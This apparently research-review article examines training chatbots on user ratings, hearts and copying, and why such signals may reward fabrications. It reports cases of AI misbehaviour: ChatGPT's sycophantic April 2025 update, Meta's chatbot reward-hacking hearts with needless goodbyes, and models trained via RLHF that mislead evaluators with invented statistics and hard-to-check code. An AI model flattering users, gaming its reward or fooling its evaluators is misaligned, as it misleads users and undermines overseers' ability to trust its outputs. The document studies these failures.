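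### ImplicitRM's results

Despite this, ImplicitRM did well in experiments. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets in which every answer had a score, labeled the answers good or bad by splitting the scores at the median, and simulated which answers users would copy. They tested how well the reward model predicted the true labels of new answers. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

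| Dataset and what its scores measure | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Some competing methods had lower average absolute error on the first two datasets, but ImplicitRM was clearly more accurate than treating every uncopied answer as disliked. The researchers also used reward models trained on the third dataset to fine-tune two small language models. After one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with ImplicitRM, an AI judge rated 93% of its responses to a set of harmful requests as safe, compared with 84% after training with the simpler reward model.

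The theorem can't explain this success because it assumes the group probabilities are correct. The simulation may explain part of it. The chance that a simulated user acted depended only on whether the answer was good, so every good answer in a dataset was equally likely to be copied. The simulation therefore left out the differences between factual answers and friendly chats that the method was developed to handle. When the copying rate is constant, the answers users copy most often are also the best ones, so a model can rank answers correctly without knowing the rate. The reward model was also built on an existing one, which had presumably already learned a lot about what people like.

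The simulated users also gave feedback far more often than real ones. In one experiment, the researchers had them copy between 10% and 90% of good answers. ImplicitRM had the largest advantage at 10%, but real users on Meta AI gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages.

### Whether the recovered preference could be the truth

Suppose ImplicitRM perfectly inferred what every user thought of every answer. The taxpayer who received an invented tribunal decision liked it and would very likely have copied it into his submission, so the method would correctly label him satisfied. If users notice 10% of fabrications and are happy with the rest, a perfect correction would label users as satisfied with the other 90%.

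The targets in the experiments were helpfulness, overall quality and harm. HelpSteer also includes correctness scores, but Wang and colleagues did not use them. Even if they had, the simulation would have treated those scores as the true labels and used them to determine which answers users copied. Real users can't copy only the correct answers unless they can recognise them.

Users' preferences would match the truth if users knew the truth before they reacted. This is most plausible for code, but even a programmer usually has to copy code before she can run it and find out whether it works. Wang and colleagues name accidental clicks as a limitation of their method and suggest making it more robust to noise. Copying a fabrication is a different kind of error, because users tend to make it on the answers that look most convincing.

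A company could apply the same mathematics to thumbs-downs, treating whether an answer contains a fabrication as the hidden quantity. The method would assume that every thumbs-down marks a fabrication that a user was willing to report, so it works only if users never press thumbs-down on answers without a fabrication. In the earlier invented example, about 94% of thumbs-downs were on such answers. The method would have treated all of them as proven fabrications, so its estimates would have been closer to a measure of general dissatisfaction.

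### Using what happens next

Another approach is to look for clues in what happens after an answer. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) study cases where the result of a decision can affect whether that result is recorded. For example, patients who feel worse may be more likely to skip a questionnaire about their health, but their later lab results are still recorded and contain information about the missing answers.

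In a chat, the next message could play this role. Suppose that among rated answers, 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones are followed by an angry message. The company assigns a value of −0.8 to each angry message and 1.2 to each calm one. It chooses these values so that bad answers average 0 and good answers average 1:

bad: 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0

good: 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1

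It then applies the same values to answers without a rating. If 200 of 1,000 unrated answers are followed by an angry message, the average is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.8, so 80% of them were good. The company doesn't need to know how likely users were to rate an answer.

Wei and colleagues developed a more general version of this method and prove that it works under certain conditions. They tested it on simulated data and on hospital records of patients with sepsis, but not on chat. One condition is that, among answers of the same quality in the same context, the user's next message is unrelated to whether they rated the answer. This is doubtful in chat, because an irritable user is probably more likely both to press thumbs-down and to write something angry.

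The correction also requires every kind of result to have some chance of being observed, so it can't account for fabrications that nobody ever reports. In the example, the figure of 60% comes from bad answers that users recognised as bad. A user who believes a fabrication will usually send a calm message, perhaps even a thank you, and the calculation will count the fabrication as a good answer.

### Outside knowledge of how often users report

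With any reliable information about the flagging rate, the company could tell which of the two worlds it was in. A rough estimate also helps. If the company has good reason to believe that users flag between 5% and 25% of fabrications, then 100 thumbs-downs imply between 400 and 2,000 fabrications. This calculation, called sensitivity analysis, shows how much the conclusion depends on an assumption the company can't test.

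*Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) argues that it is hard to show that any model of missing data is plausible in practice, and suggests repeating an analysis under many models. Training can use the same idea. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes earlier work that assumes limits on how wrong the propensities could be and trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case within them. Frauen and colleagues list sensitivity analysis and explicit models of missing data among the open research topics in training on human preferences, so these methods are not yet routine there.

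A range for the flagging rate helps us judge how serious the problem is, but it is less useful for training because it does not show which of the 9,900 unrated answers contain fabrications.

### Asking users at random

The company could ask users for a rating after randomly chosen answers. If everyone replied, this sample would have no missing ratings, and the company could compare it with the ratings users give voluntarily. Yahoo!'s random songs served the same purpose. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct propensities estimated from a much larger biased set.

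Some users will not reply. Video services have the same problem with satisfaction questionnaires, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) mentions attempts to correct the replies with inverse propensity weighting. Random requests still remove one source of bias, because users no longer choose which answers they are asked about.

Random requests can distinguish the two worlds if users notice fabrications without reporting them, but not if users miss the fabrications. Suppose users notice every fabrication but rarely press the button. If the company asks everyone, 4% of users in World A and 20% in World B will say that the answer was false. Now suppose users report every fabrication they notice, but notice only 25% of them in World A and 5% in World B. Asking everyone then produces complaints about 1% of answers in both worlds,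 as before. A request might prompt some users to check the answer, but the company can't rely on that.

### Checking a random sample for truth

The remaining option is to fact-check some of the answers. If the company checks 200 of the 10,000 answers at random, it should find about 8 fabrications in World A and about 40 in World B. These numbers will vary by chance, but not nearly enough to confuse the two worlds. Bekker and Davis likewise suggest labelling a small random sample to estimate how common positive cases are, and Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing their estimate with a small set of answers that people have judged.

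The sample has to include answers that nobody flagged. If the company checked only the 100 flagged answers, it would find 100 fabrications in either world and learn nothing about the rest. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues for collecting preference data deliberately instead of relying on what users happen to provide.

Once the company knows how many fabrications there are, it can calculate what share of them users flag and use that rate to interpret later thumbs-downs. But the rate will be an average over all kinds of fabrication, and it will change if users become more alert or the assistant starts making different errors, so the company would have to repeat the check.

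A random sample also contains fabrications that users never report. Suppose the 1,000 fabrications from the earlier example, of which 800 are never noticed, are spread over 10,000 answers. If the company checks 500 of those answers at random, it should find about 50 fabrications, including about 40 that users never notice. User ratings would have identified none of those 40, although 40 examples are not many for training a reward model.

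## What happened when companies trained on user reactions

OpenAI and Meta have described the results of four projects in which they trained chatbots on user reactions without first solving the problem of missing ratings. The results bear mainly on the fifth condition, that a reward model built on the ratings separates true claims from false ones. Both companies closely measured whether users liked the new versions but published no figures on how often those versions invented facts.

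### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version on April 28, which took about a day.

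The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model handled memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed the combination, which it said had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

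Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had this fault, so the signal added in April cannot be the whole explanation.

Users' choices between pairs of answers may also have contributed. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Comparisons avoid some of the problems with ratings of single answers, so if these choices also taught the model to flatter, collecting reactions more carefully would not have been enough to prevent it.

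People who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that heavy training on user signals brought little improvement on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. This is the closest thing to a result on factual accuracy in the ChatGPT case, but the sources are anonymous, there are no figures, and a science test doesn't measure how often a model invents a court decision.

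OpenAI defends the thumbs signal as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that a thumbs-down usually means the answer was false.

### Why the tests before release missed the problem

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing the groups. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the sycophantic version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the version felt off, but the company relied on the test results.

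OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so the company was judging the update partly by the same kind of reaction it had used in training. An assistant that has learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery will also do well in a test that counts them. The tests would have been no better at catching fabrications. If an update doubled the number of invented tribunal decisions and users believed all of them, the ratings could easily improve.

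OpenAI had separate tests for hallucination, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. It published no hallucination results for this update. Afterwards, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and other behaviour problems as possible reasons not to launch a model.

OpenAI also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. This could in principle catch some fabrications, since a taxpayer who learns at a hearing that his precedents were made up may stop using the product. But the sycophantic version had also done well on daily return, so the company would need to track users for much longer than a day. It would then have to work out which of the many answers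 a user received had made him leave.

OpenAI continued to use user reactions. In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal report that Low reposts. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop such feedback from having too much influence.

### A reward model that predicted hearts but not truth

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a better test of the fifth condition, because Han and colleagues examined the reward model separately from the chatbot they trained with it. They first tried it on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last one in its training data. Given one message with a heart and one without, chosen at random, the model scored the first one higher 85% of the time. (Researchers call this figure the AUROC and write it as 0.85; guessing would give 0.5.)

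The researchers then used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta had already tested on users, on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in the live tests. Meta could therefore predict quite well, before releasing a new version, whether it would attract more hearts.

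The reward model was much worse at recognising facts. The researchers read messages that had received hearts and found encouraging words, friendly endings to conversations and "factual answers that are perceived as correct". Although the training data therefore included some approval of answers that seemed true, they wrote in an appendix that the finished model "appears to be poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses". They concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

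They give no figure for this weakness and don't describe how they tested it, so we can't tell how poor the model was. The finding is still the most direct evidence on the fifth condition from any of the four projects, and it suggests that a reward model can predict reactions very well without learning much about truth.

Part of the cause may be that users who believe an invented decision can give it a heart as readily as a real one. The size of the reward model may also matter. Meta built it from a language model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and used it to score a chatbot with 70 billion. The smaller model may not have learned enough to detect the larger one's false statements. If so, a larger reward model trained on the same hearts might do somewhat better.

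Hearts also record only positive reactions. An answer without a heart could be a sound one that the user read and forgot, a fabrication they believed, or a fabrication that infuriated them. Thumbs-downs would at least distinguish some of the fabrications that infuriated users, so Meta's result does not show that a reward model trained on thumbs-downs would be equally bad with facts.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were plentiful enough, easy to interpret and associated with long-term satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds. These are good reasons for using hearts to measure satisfaction, but none of them concerns accuracy. The researchers recommend checking factuality separately before a release,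 because the heart score mainly captures a positive tone.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

The researchers next used the reward model to train two versions of the chatbot and compared them with an otherwise identical version trained without heart reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
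|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The rate of hearts rose most in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores from a different reward model, trained on annotators' choices, fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

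The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward score by favoring something that is associated with good ratings but isn't what the designers wanted. People often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

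Meta had prevented one familiar kind of reward hacking. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers made sure that the heart score had little to do with length, and the trained chatbot's answers stayed about as long as before. A company can block a shortcut that it knows about and can measure. It can also count goodbyes once somebody notices them, but counting invented tribunal decisions is much harder because someone has to look up each one.

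Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to make up for the reward model's low scores for justified refusals. A company could likewise add a reward for accuracy to deal with fabrications, but then that reward would be removing them, rather than the ratings. Meta had no accuracy reward in this experiment. The researchers measured helpfulness, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and hearts for all three versions, but not factual accuracy.

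### Which message earned the reaction

The goodbyes arose partly because a user who sends a heart at the end of a conversation may be thanking the assistant for everything that came before. Working out which part of a conversation deserves a reaction is called credit assignment. Suppose the assistant gives the taxpayer an invented decision in its first message, and he thanks it and moves on to his statement. Five messages later, he asks for the full text of the decision, and the assistant replies that it cannot find one. He presses thumbs-down on that reply, the only honest thing it has told him about the decision. A reward model trained on this rating would learn to score the honest reply lower, but not the fabrication.

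Comparing two answers to the same conversation makes it easier to tell how much of a reaction was due to the answer, because the effect of everything before the last message cancels out. Each user rating comes from a different conversation, so the reward model has to learn to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the earlier conversation without such a comparison.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses. From each pair they kept one response at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. They then trained one reward model on these single responses and another on the full pairs, and tested both on new pairs. The model trained on single responses was only 3%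 less accurate, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

This is encouraging for using thumbs ratings, as it shows that a reward model can learn to rank answers without seeing two answers to the same prompt. But the test left out most of what makes real ratings difficult to use. Each label came from an annotator who had compared two responses, so it still reflected that comparison after one response was discarded. Every remaining response had a label, whereas most chat answers have none. Because the responses were picked at random, about half were good for any kind of prompt, so the model couldn't improve its predictions by recognising the topic. Annotators also judged which response was more helpful, not which was true.

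### Four biases in models of thumbs ratings

Meta later ran into these difficulties in a product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict user reactions, including thumbs ratings, and concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. They found four biases.

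When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often waited until it gave a concrete answer before giving a thumbs-up. The model therefore learned to prefer giving long answers over asking questions. In the heart experiment, both versions trained on hearts similarly asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An assistant trained this way might list precedents for the taxpayer right away instead of first asking what kind of support payment his dispute concerns.

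Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The model came to favour pleasantries, much as Meta's heart model had. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The third bias came from differences between topics. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model could predict ratings from the topic alone, regardless of the answer's quality. Suppose users rate 10,000 answers on each of two topics, and 90% of ratings are thumbs-up on one topic but only 50% on the other. A model that uses only the topic would have an AUROC of about 0.74. Some of the heart model's 0.85 may have come from this shortcut, since hearts were more common in some kinds of conversation. The shortcut could not have contributed to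 the correlation of 0.95, because every version answered the same prompts.

A reward model that has learned only the topic is useless for training. If a user asks about tax tribunals, all of the assistant's candidate answers will be about tax tribunals, so they would all get the same score, whether or not they cited an invented decision.

Finally, the models' predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer. If the taxpayer was already furious with the tax authority, the model would predict a thumbs-down whatever the assistant wrote next.

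Despite these biases, the ratings worked reasonably well for comparing chatbots that nobody had trained to maximise them. In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-ups and whether a user would continue the conversation mostly matched Meta's main reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better. Training a chatbot to maximise the ratings makes them less reliable, because it reinforces any feature that raises the score. Goodbyes, for example, had been a fair sign of a pleasant conversation until the chatbot learned to say them whether or not the conversation was pleasant.

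### Version 12 and the decision to use thumbs only for ranking

The project's main reward, which was based on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers, could also go wrong. In November 2024, Nie and colleagues tested version 12. On prompts from user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On prompts from internal conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the share of users who were active barely changed, and activity among those who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

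The researchers attribute this to overfitting: the chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that did not carry over to real users. Version 12 showed that heavy training can exploit even a reward model built on paid comparisons, though it did not test training directly on thumbs. The researchers cite this result as one reason for not training directly on thumbs, whose biases were harder to control.

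They now recommend keeping the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. Their own results don't fit this rule well. Versions 11 and 14 reached 66.5% and 68.1% on user conversations and were among the most successful. The large gap between the results on user and internal conversations may have been the better warning sign.

The fall in activity alerted Meta to version 12's failure, but fabrications that users believe might cause no such fall.

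After this, the researchers used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The researchers kept two of the five reactions they had tried to predict, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They dropped thumbs-downs, saying only that the two they kept had performed consistently and reliably.

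Ranking can only choose among answers that the chatbot already writes, which limits the harm a biased model can do but also the good that ranking can do. If all the candidates cite invented decisions, the best-ranked one will still contain a fabrication. If one candidate says that no decision is known, ranking helps only if the model ranks that answer first. Ranking doesn't rule out reward hacking either. The heart experiment also chose the best of four candidates, but it repeated this about 10,000 times, and goodbyes still became more common. A low weight on user reactions and a small number of rounds probably matter more than ranking itself.

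Nie and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Version 7 scored 79.5%, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it was based on, and most later versions scored around 84% or 85%. The chatbot evidently had not forgotten much, but choosing among given answers is a poor test of whether it invents facts in conversation. Nie and colleagues did not measure that, and users of a product built around fictional characters often want it to invent things.

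### The better results of BlenderBot 3x

The most encouraging results come from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which describes how Meta turned its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 into BlenderBot 3x. Paid crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new version's responses good, up from 85.3%. Among ordinary users, thumbs-ups rose from 2.12% of responses to 3.47%, and thumbs-downs fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. The user comparison covered only 957 conversations, so the small fall in thumbs-downs could be due to chance.

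Much of the improvement depended on paid labels. A reward model trained on the users' 94,428 ratings agreed with a set of unanimous crowdworker judgements 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels, about a quarter as many, reached 88.8%, and adding the users' ratings to those labels brought it to 89.2%. The test favoured crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers had also supplied the correct answers.

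The researchers compared several ways of using the ratings on a smaller version of the chatbot. Training directly on users' ratings brought no significant gain. They got better results by first training a reward model on the ratings, then using it to label all the chatbot's past messages as good or bad. Adding crowdworker labels to the reward model improved the results further.

These experiments also provide some support for thumbs-downs. The training method, called the Cringe loss, makes good responses more likely and makes bad ones less likely by contrasting each word of a bad response with a plausible alternative. The researchers measured how closely the chatbot's responses matched the wording of responses written by experts. The score was 16.5 before training, 16.6 after training only on good examples and 17.5 after training on both. By this measure, nearly all the benefit came from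 including bad examples, which a system based on hearts does not have.

The same data allow a rough check of OpenAI's claim about what a thumbs-down usually means. Crowdworkers judged samples of messages that users had disliked for various reasons. When the samples are weighted by how common each reason was, the crowdworkers considered about 51% of the disliked messages bad, compared with 17.5% of messages that nobody had rated. Disliked messages were therefore about three times as likely to be judged bad, but the crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with nearly half of them. Some users may have disliked good messages, and others may have noticed faults that the crowdworkers missed.

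None of this shows that BlenderBot 3x made up fewer facts. Users who disliked a message could call it off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or "other", and crowdworkers could also say that it repeated itself or ignored the previous message. The reported categories do not include falsehood, so a fluent, relevant fabrication could easily count as a good response. The paper also reports no fact-checking of either version.

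In one of the safety experiments, the researchers gave the small chatbot examples of its own unsafe messages as things not to say. It often became incoherent, and the share of its responses that the reward model rated as good fell from 90% to 71%. The researchers suspect that the chatbot had too few examples of what to say instead, which is also a difficulty with fabrications.

They then tried pairing unsafe situations with a polite suggestion to change the subject. To keep the chatbot from overusing this reply, they also marked it as a bad response in harmless conversations. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe responses rose from about 60% to over 99%, and the share of good responses overall stayed at 90%. A thumbs-down on an invented tribunal decision likewise shows only what not to say, so the company would have to find the right reply elsewhere.

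## Whether ratings favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance

When no helpful tribunal decision exists, training can meet the sixth condition only by teaching the assistant to admit its ignorance. This requires raters to score such admissions higher than invented decisions.

### The average score of a guess

Suppose training counts a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0. The assistant is unsure of an answer and can either guess confidently or abstain. As before, n is the noticing rate, but the other letters have new meanings:

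- p is the chance that the guess is right.
- u is the chance of a thumbs-up for an answer the user believes.
- d is the chance of a thumbs-down for an error the user notices.
- a is the chance of a thumbs-down for an abstention.

A right guess scores u on average. If the guess is wrong, the user either believes it, with probability 1 − n, or notices the error, with probability n. It therefore scores (1 − n)u − nd on average, while an abstention scores −a. Guessing wins when

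pu + (1 − p)[(1 − n)u − nd] > −a.

Rearranging this shows how often users have to notice errors before abstention wins:

n > (u + a) / [(1 − p)(u + d)].

In an invented example, the guess has a 20% chance of being right, 2% of users give a thumbs-up to an answer they believe, 10% give a thumbs-down to an error they notice, and 3% give a thumbs-down to an abstention. The right-hand side is then 0.05 / 0.096, so abstention scores better only if users notice more than about 52% of errors, even though noticed errors are rated five times as often as believed answers.

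The same formula gives the confidence an assistant would need before a guess paid off.

| Share of errors that users notice | Guessing wins if the chance of being right is above |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 58% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 52% | 20% |
| Below 42% | 0% (guessing always wins) |

The last row describes the taxpayer's case, in which any citation the assistant gives is certain to be wrong. If users notice 10% of invented decisions, these still average +0.008, while the honest reply averages −0.03.

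Users' dislike of abstentions is only part of the reason. If nobody ever pressed thumbs-down on an abstention, the noticing rate needed in the first example would still be 21%, down from 52%, because users would still give some thumbs-ups to errors they believed. To remove guessing's advantage entirely, users would have to give thumbs-ups to abstentions as often as to answers they believe.

The result also depends on what developers do with unrated answers. If developers leave these out, as the BlenderBot project did, the reward model learns to predict the share of an answer's ratings that are thumbs-up. In the example, abstentions receive only thumbs-downs, so their share is zero. A guess with a 20% chance of being right gets 23% thumbs-up when users notice half of all errors, and its share stays above zero however many errors they notice, so guessing always scores higher than abstaining.

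### Tests that reward guessing

Ordinary exams also encourage guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expand the argument of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* and trace confident errors to two stages of development. In the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a birthday mentioned once in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

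Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers choose models and methods largely by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in OpenAI's 2025 preprint gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a ten-point scale, on which an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

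OpenAI illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The model is to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A guess then averages

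p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. They applied it to four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered every model's score, and GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the method raised every score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

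Thumbs ratings can encourage guessing even more than an ordinary test, which gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention. In the invented example, if users notice 10% of errors, a right guess scores 0.05 more than an abstention and a wrong guess scores 0.038 more, about three-quarters as much. Users would have to notice 42% of errors before a wrong guess scored no better than an abstention.

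### Counting thumbs-downs more heavily

A company could try to imitate the penalty by giving each thumbs-down more weight. But counting every thumbs-down ten times would lower the noticing rate needed in the example only from 52% to 39%, because thumbs-downs on abstentions would also count ten times.

The company could also ignore ratings on abstentions and score every abstention as zero. Abstaining would then score higher than guessing even if users noticed only 2.5% of errors, which seems to solve the problem.

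But users also press thumbs-down on correct answers. Suppose a correct answer gets a thumbs-up from 2% of users and a thumbs-down from 0.2%. With thumbs-down weighted tenfold, its average score is zero, no better than an abstention. If 2% press thumbs-down because the answer is unwelcome, the average falls to −0.18. Training would then teach the assistant to say it didn't know whether the taxpayer had a weak case, even when it did. The penalty in a test works because it applies only to wrong answers, and a thumbs-down does not identify those reliably.

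### How people rate expressed doubt

The assistant could also give its best guess and say it is unsure, which would not count as a confident fabrication. The research on how people rate such answers mostly concerns paid annotators and comparisons between answers, so it is only indirect evidence about thumbs ratings.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which language models gave answers in more and less assertive styles. Annotators trusted the assertive answers more and were less likely to identify factual errors in them, so an assertive style lowers n in the formula. The two styles also differed in how complex the answers seemed, which makes the effect of assertiveness harder to isolate.

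Annotators may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with statements that expressed certainty or doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements that expressed certainty only 0.82. In the human ratings, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the answers that annotators rejected. The consistent pattern was a bias against expressions of doubt. Ratings could still favour a confident fabrication, because it can be a plain statement, such as an invented decision given with a year and a reference number.

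More recent reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the models tested scored a direct wrong answer significantly higher than a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. A good reward model should score the hedged version higher when the answer is wrong, though it can reasonably score the direct version higher when the answer is right, because needless hedging makes an answer less useful. The researchers developed a correction that reduced the bias in every model they tested, so a company could adjust a reward model after training.

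Users may also rate an abstention lower when it contradicts what they hope or assume. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people prefer responses that agree with them. A taxpayer convinced that a helpful precedent exists will prefer an invented one to an admission that the assistant knows of none. Meta's reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, which suggests that this problem also arises with reactions from real users.

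### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The formula treats n as fixed, but training can change it. If users give thumbs-downs only for errors they notice, training can reduce thumbs-downs by making errors harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human evaluators. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model built on human judgements.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two different reward models, one built on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from a public site that compares chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot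 study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after training.

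| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes comparing chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first row, the noticing rate fell from 59% to 35%. With the invented values used earlier, that drop would be enough to switch the ratings from rewarding abstention to rewarding guesses. Evaluators' overall error rate in this setting rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

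The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant, but its inventions were more persuasive afterwards. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator agreed, citing the "statement and statistics". Wrong programs also became harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests.

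### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o rated between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for almost every question.

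They then repeated the version with the general reward model, supplying the full passages and using a newer language model. Training now raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%.

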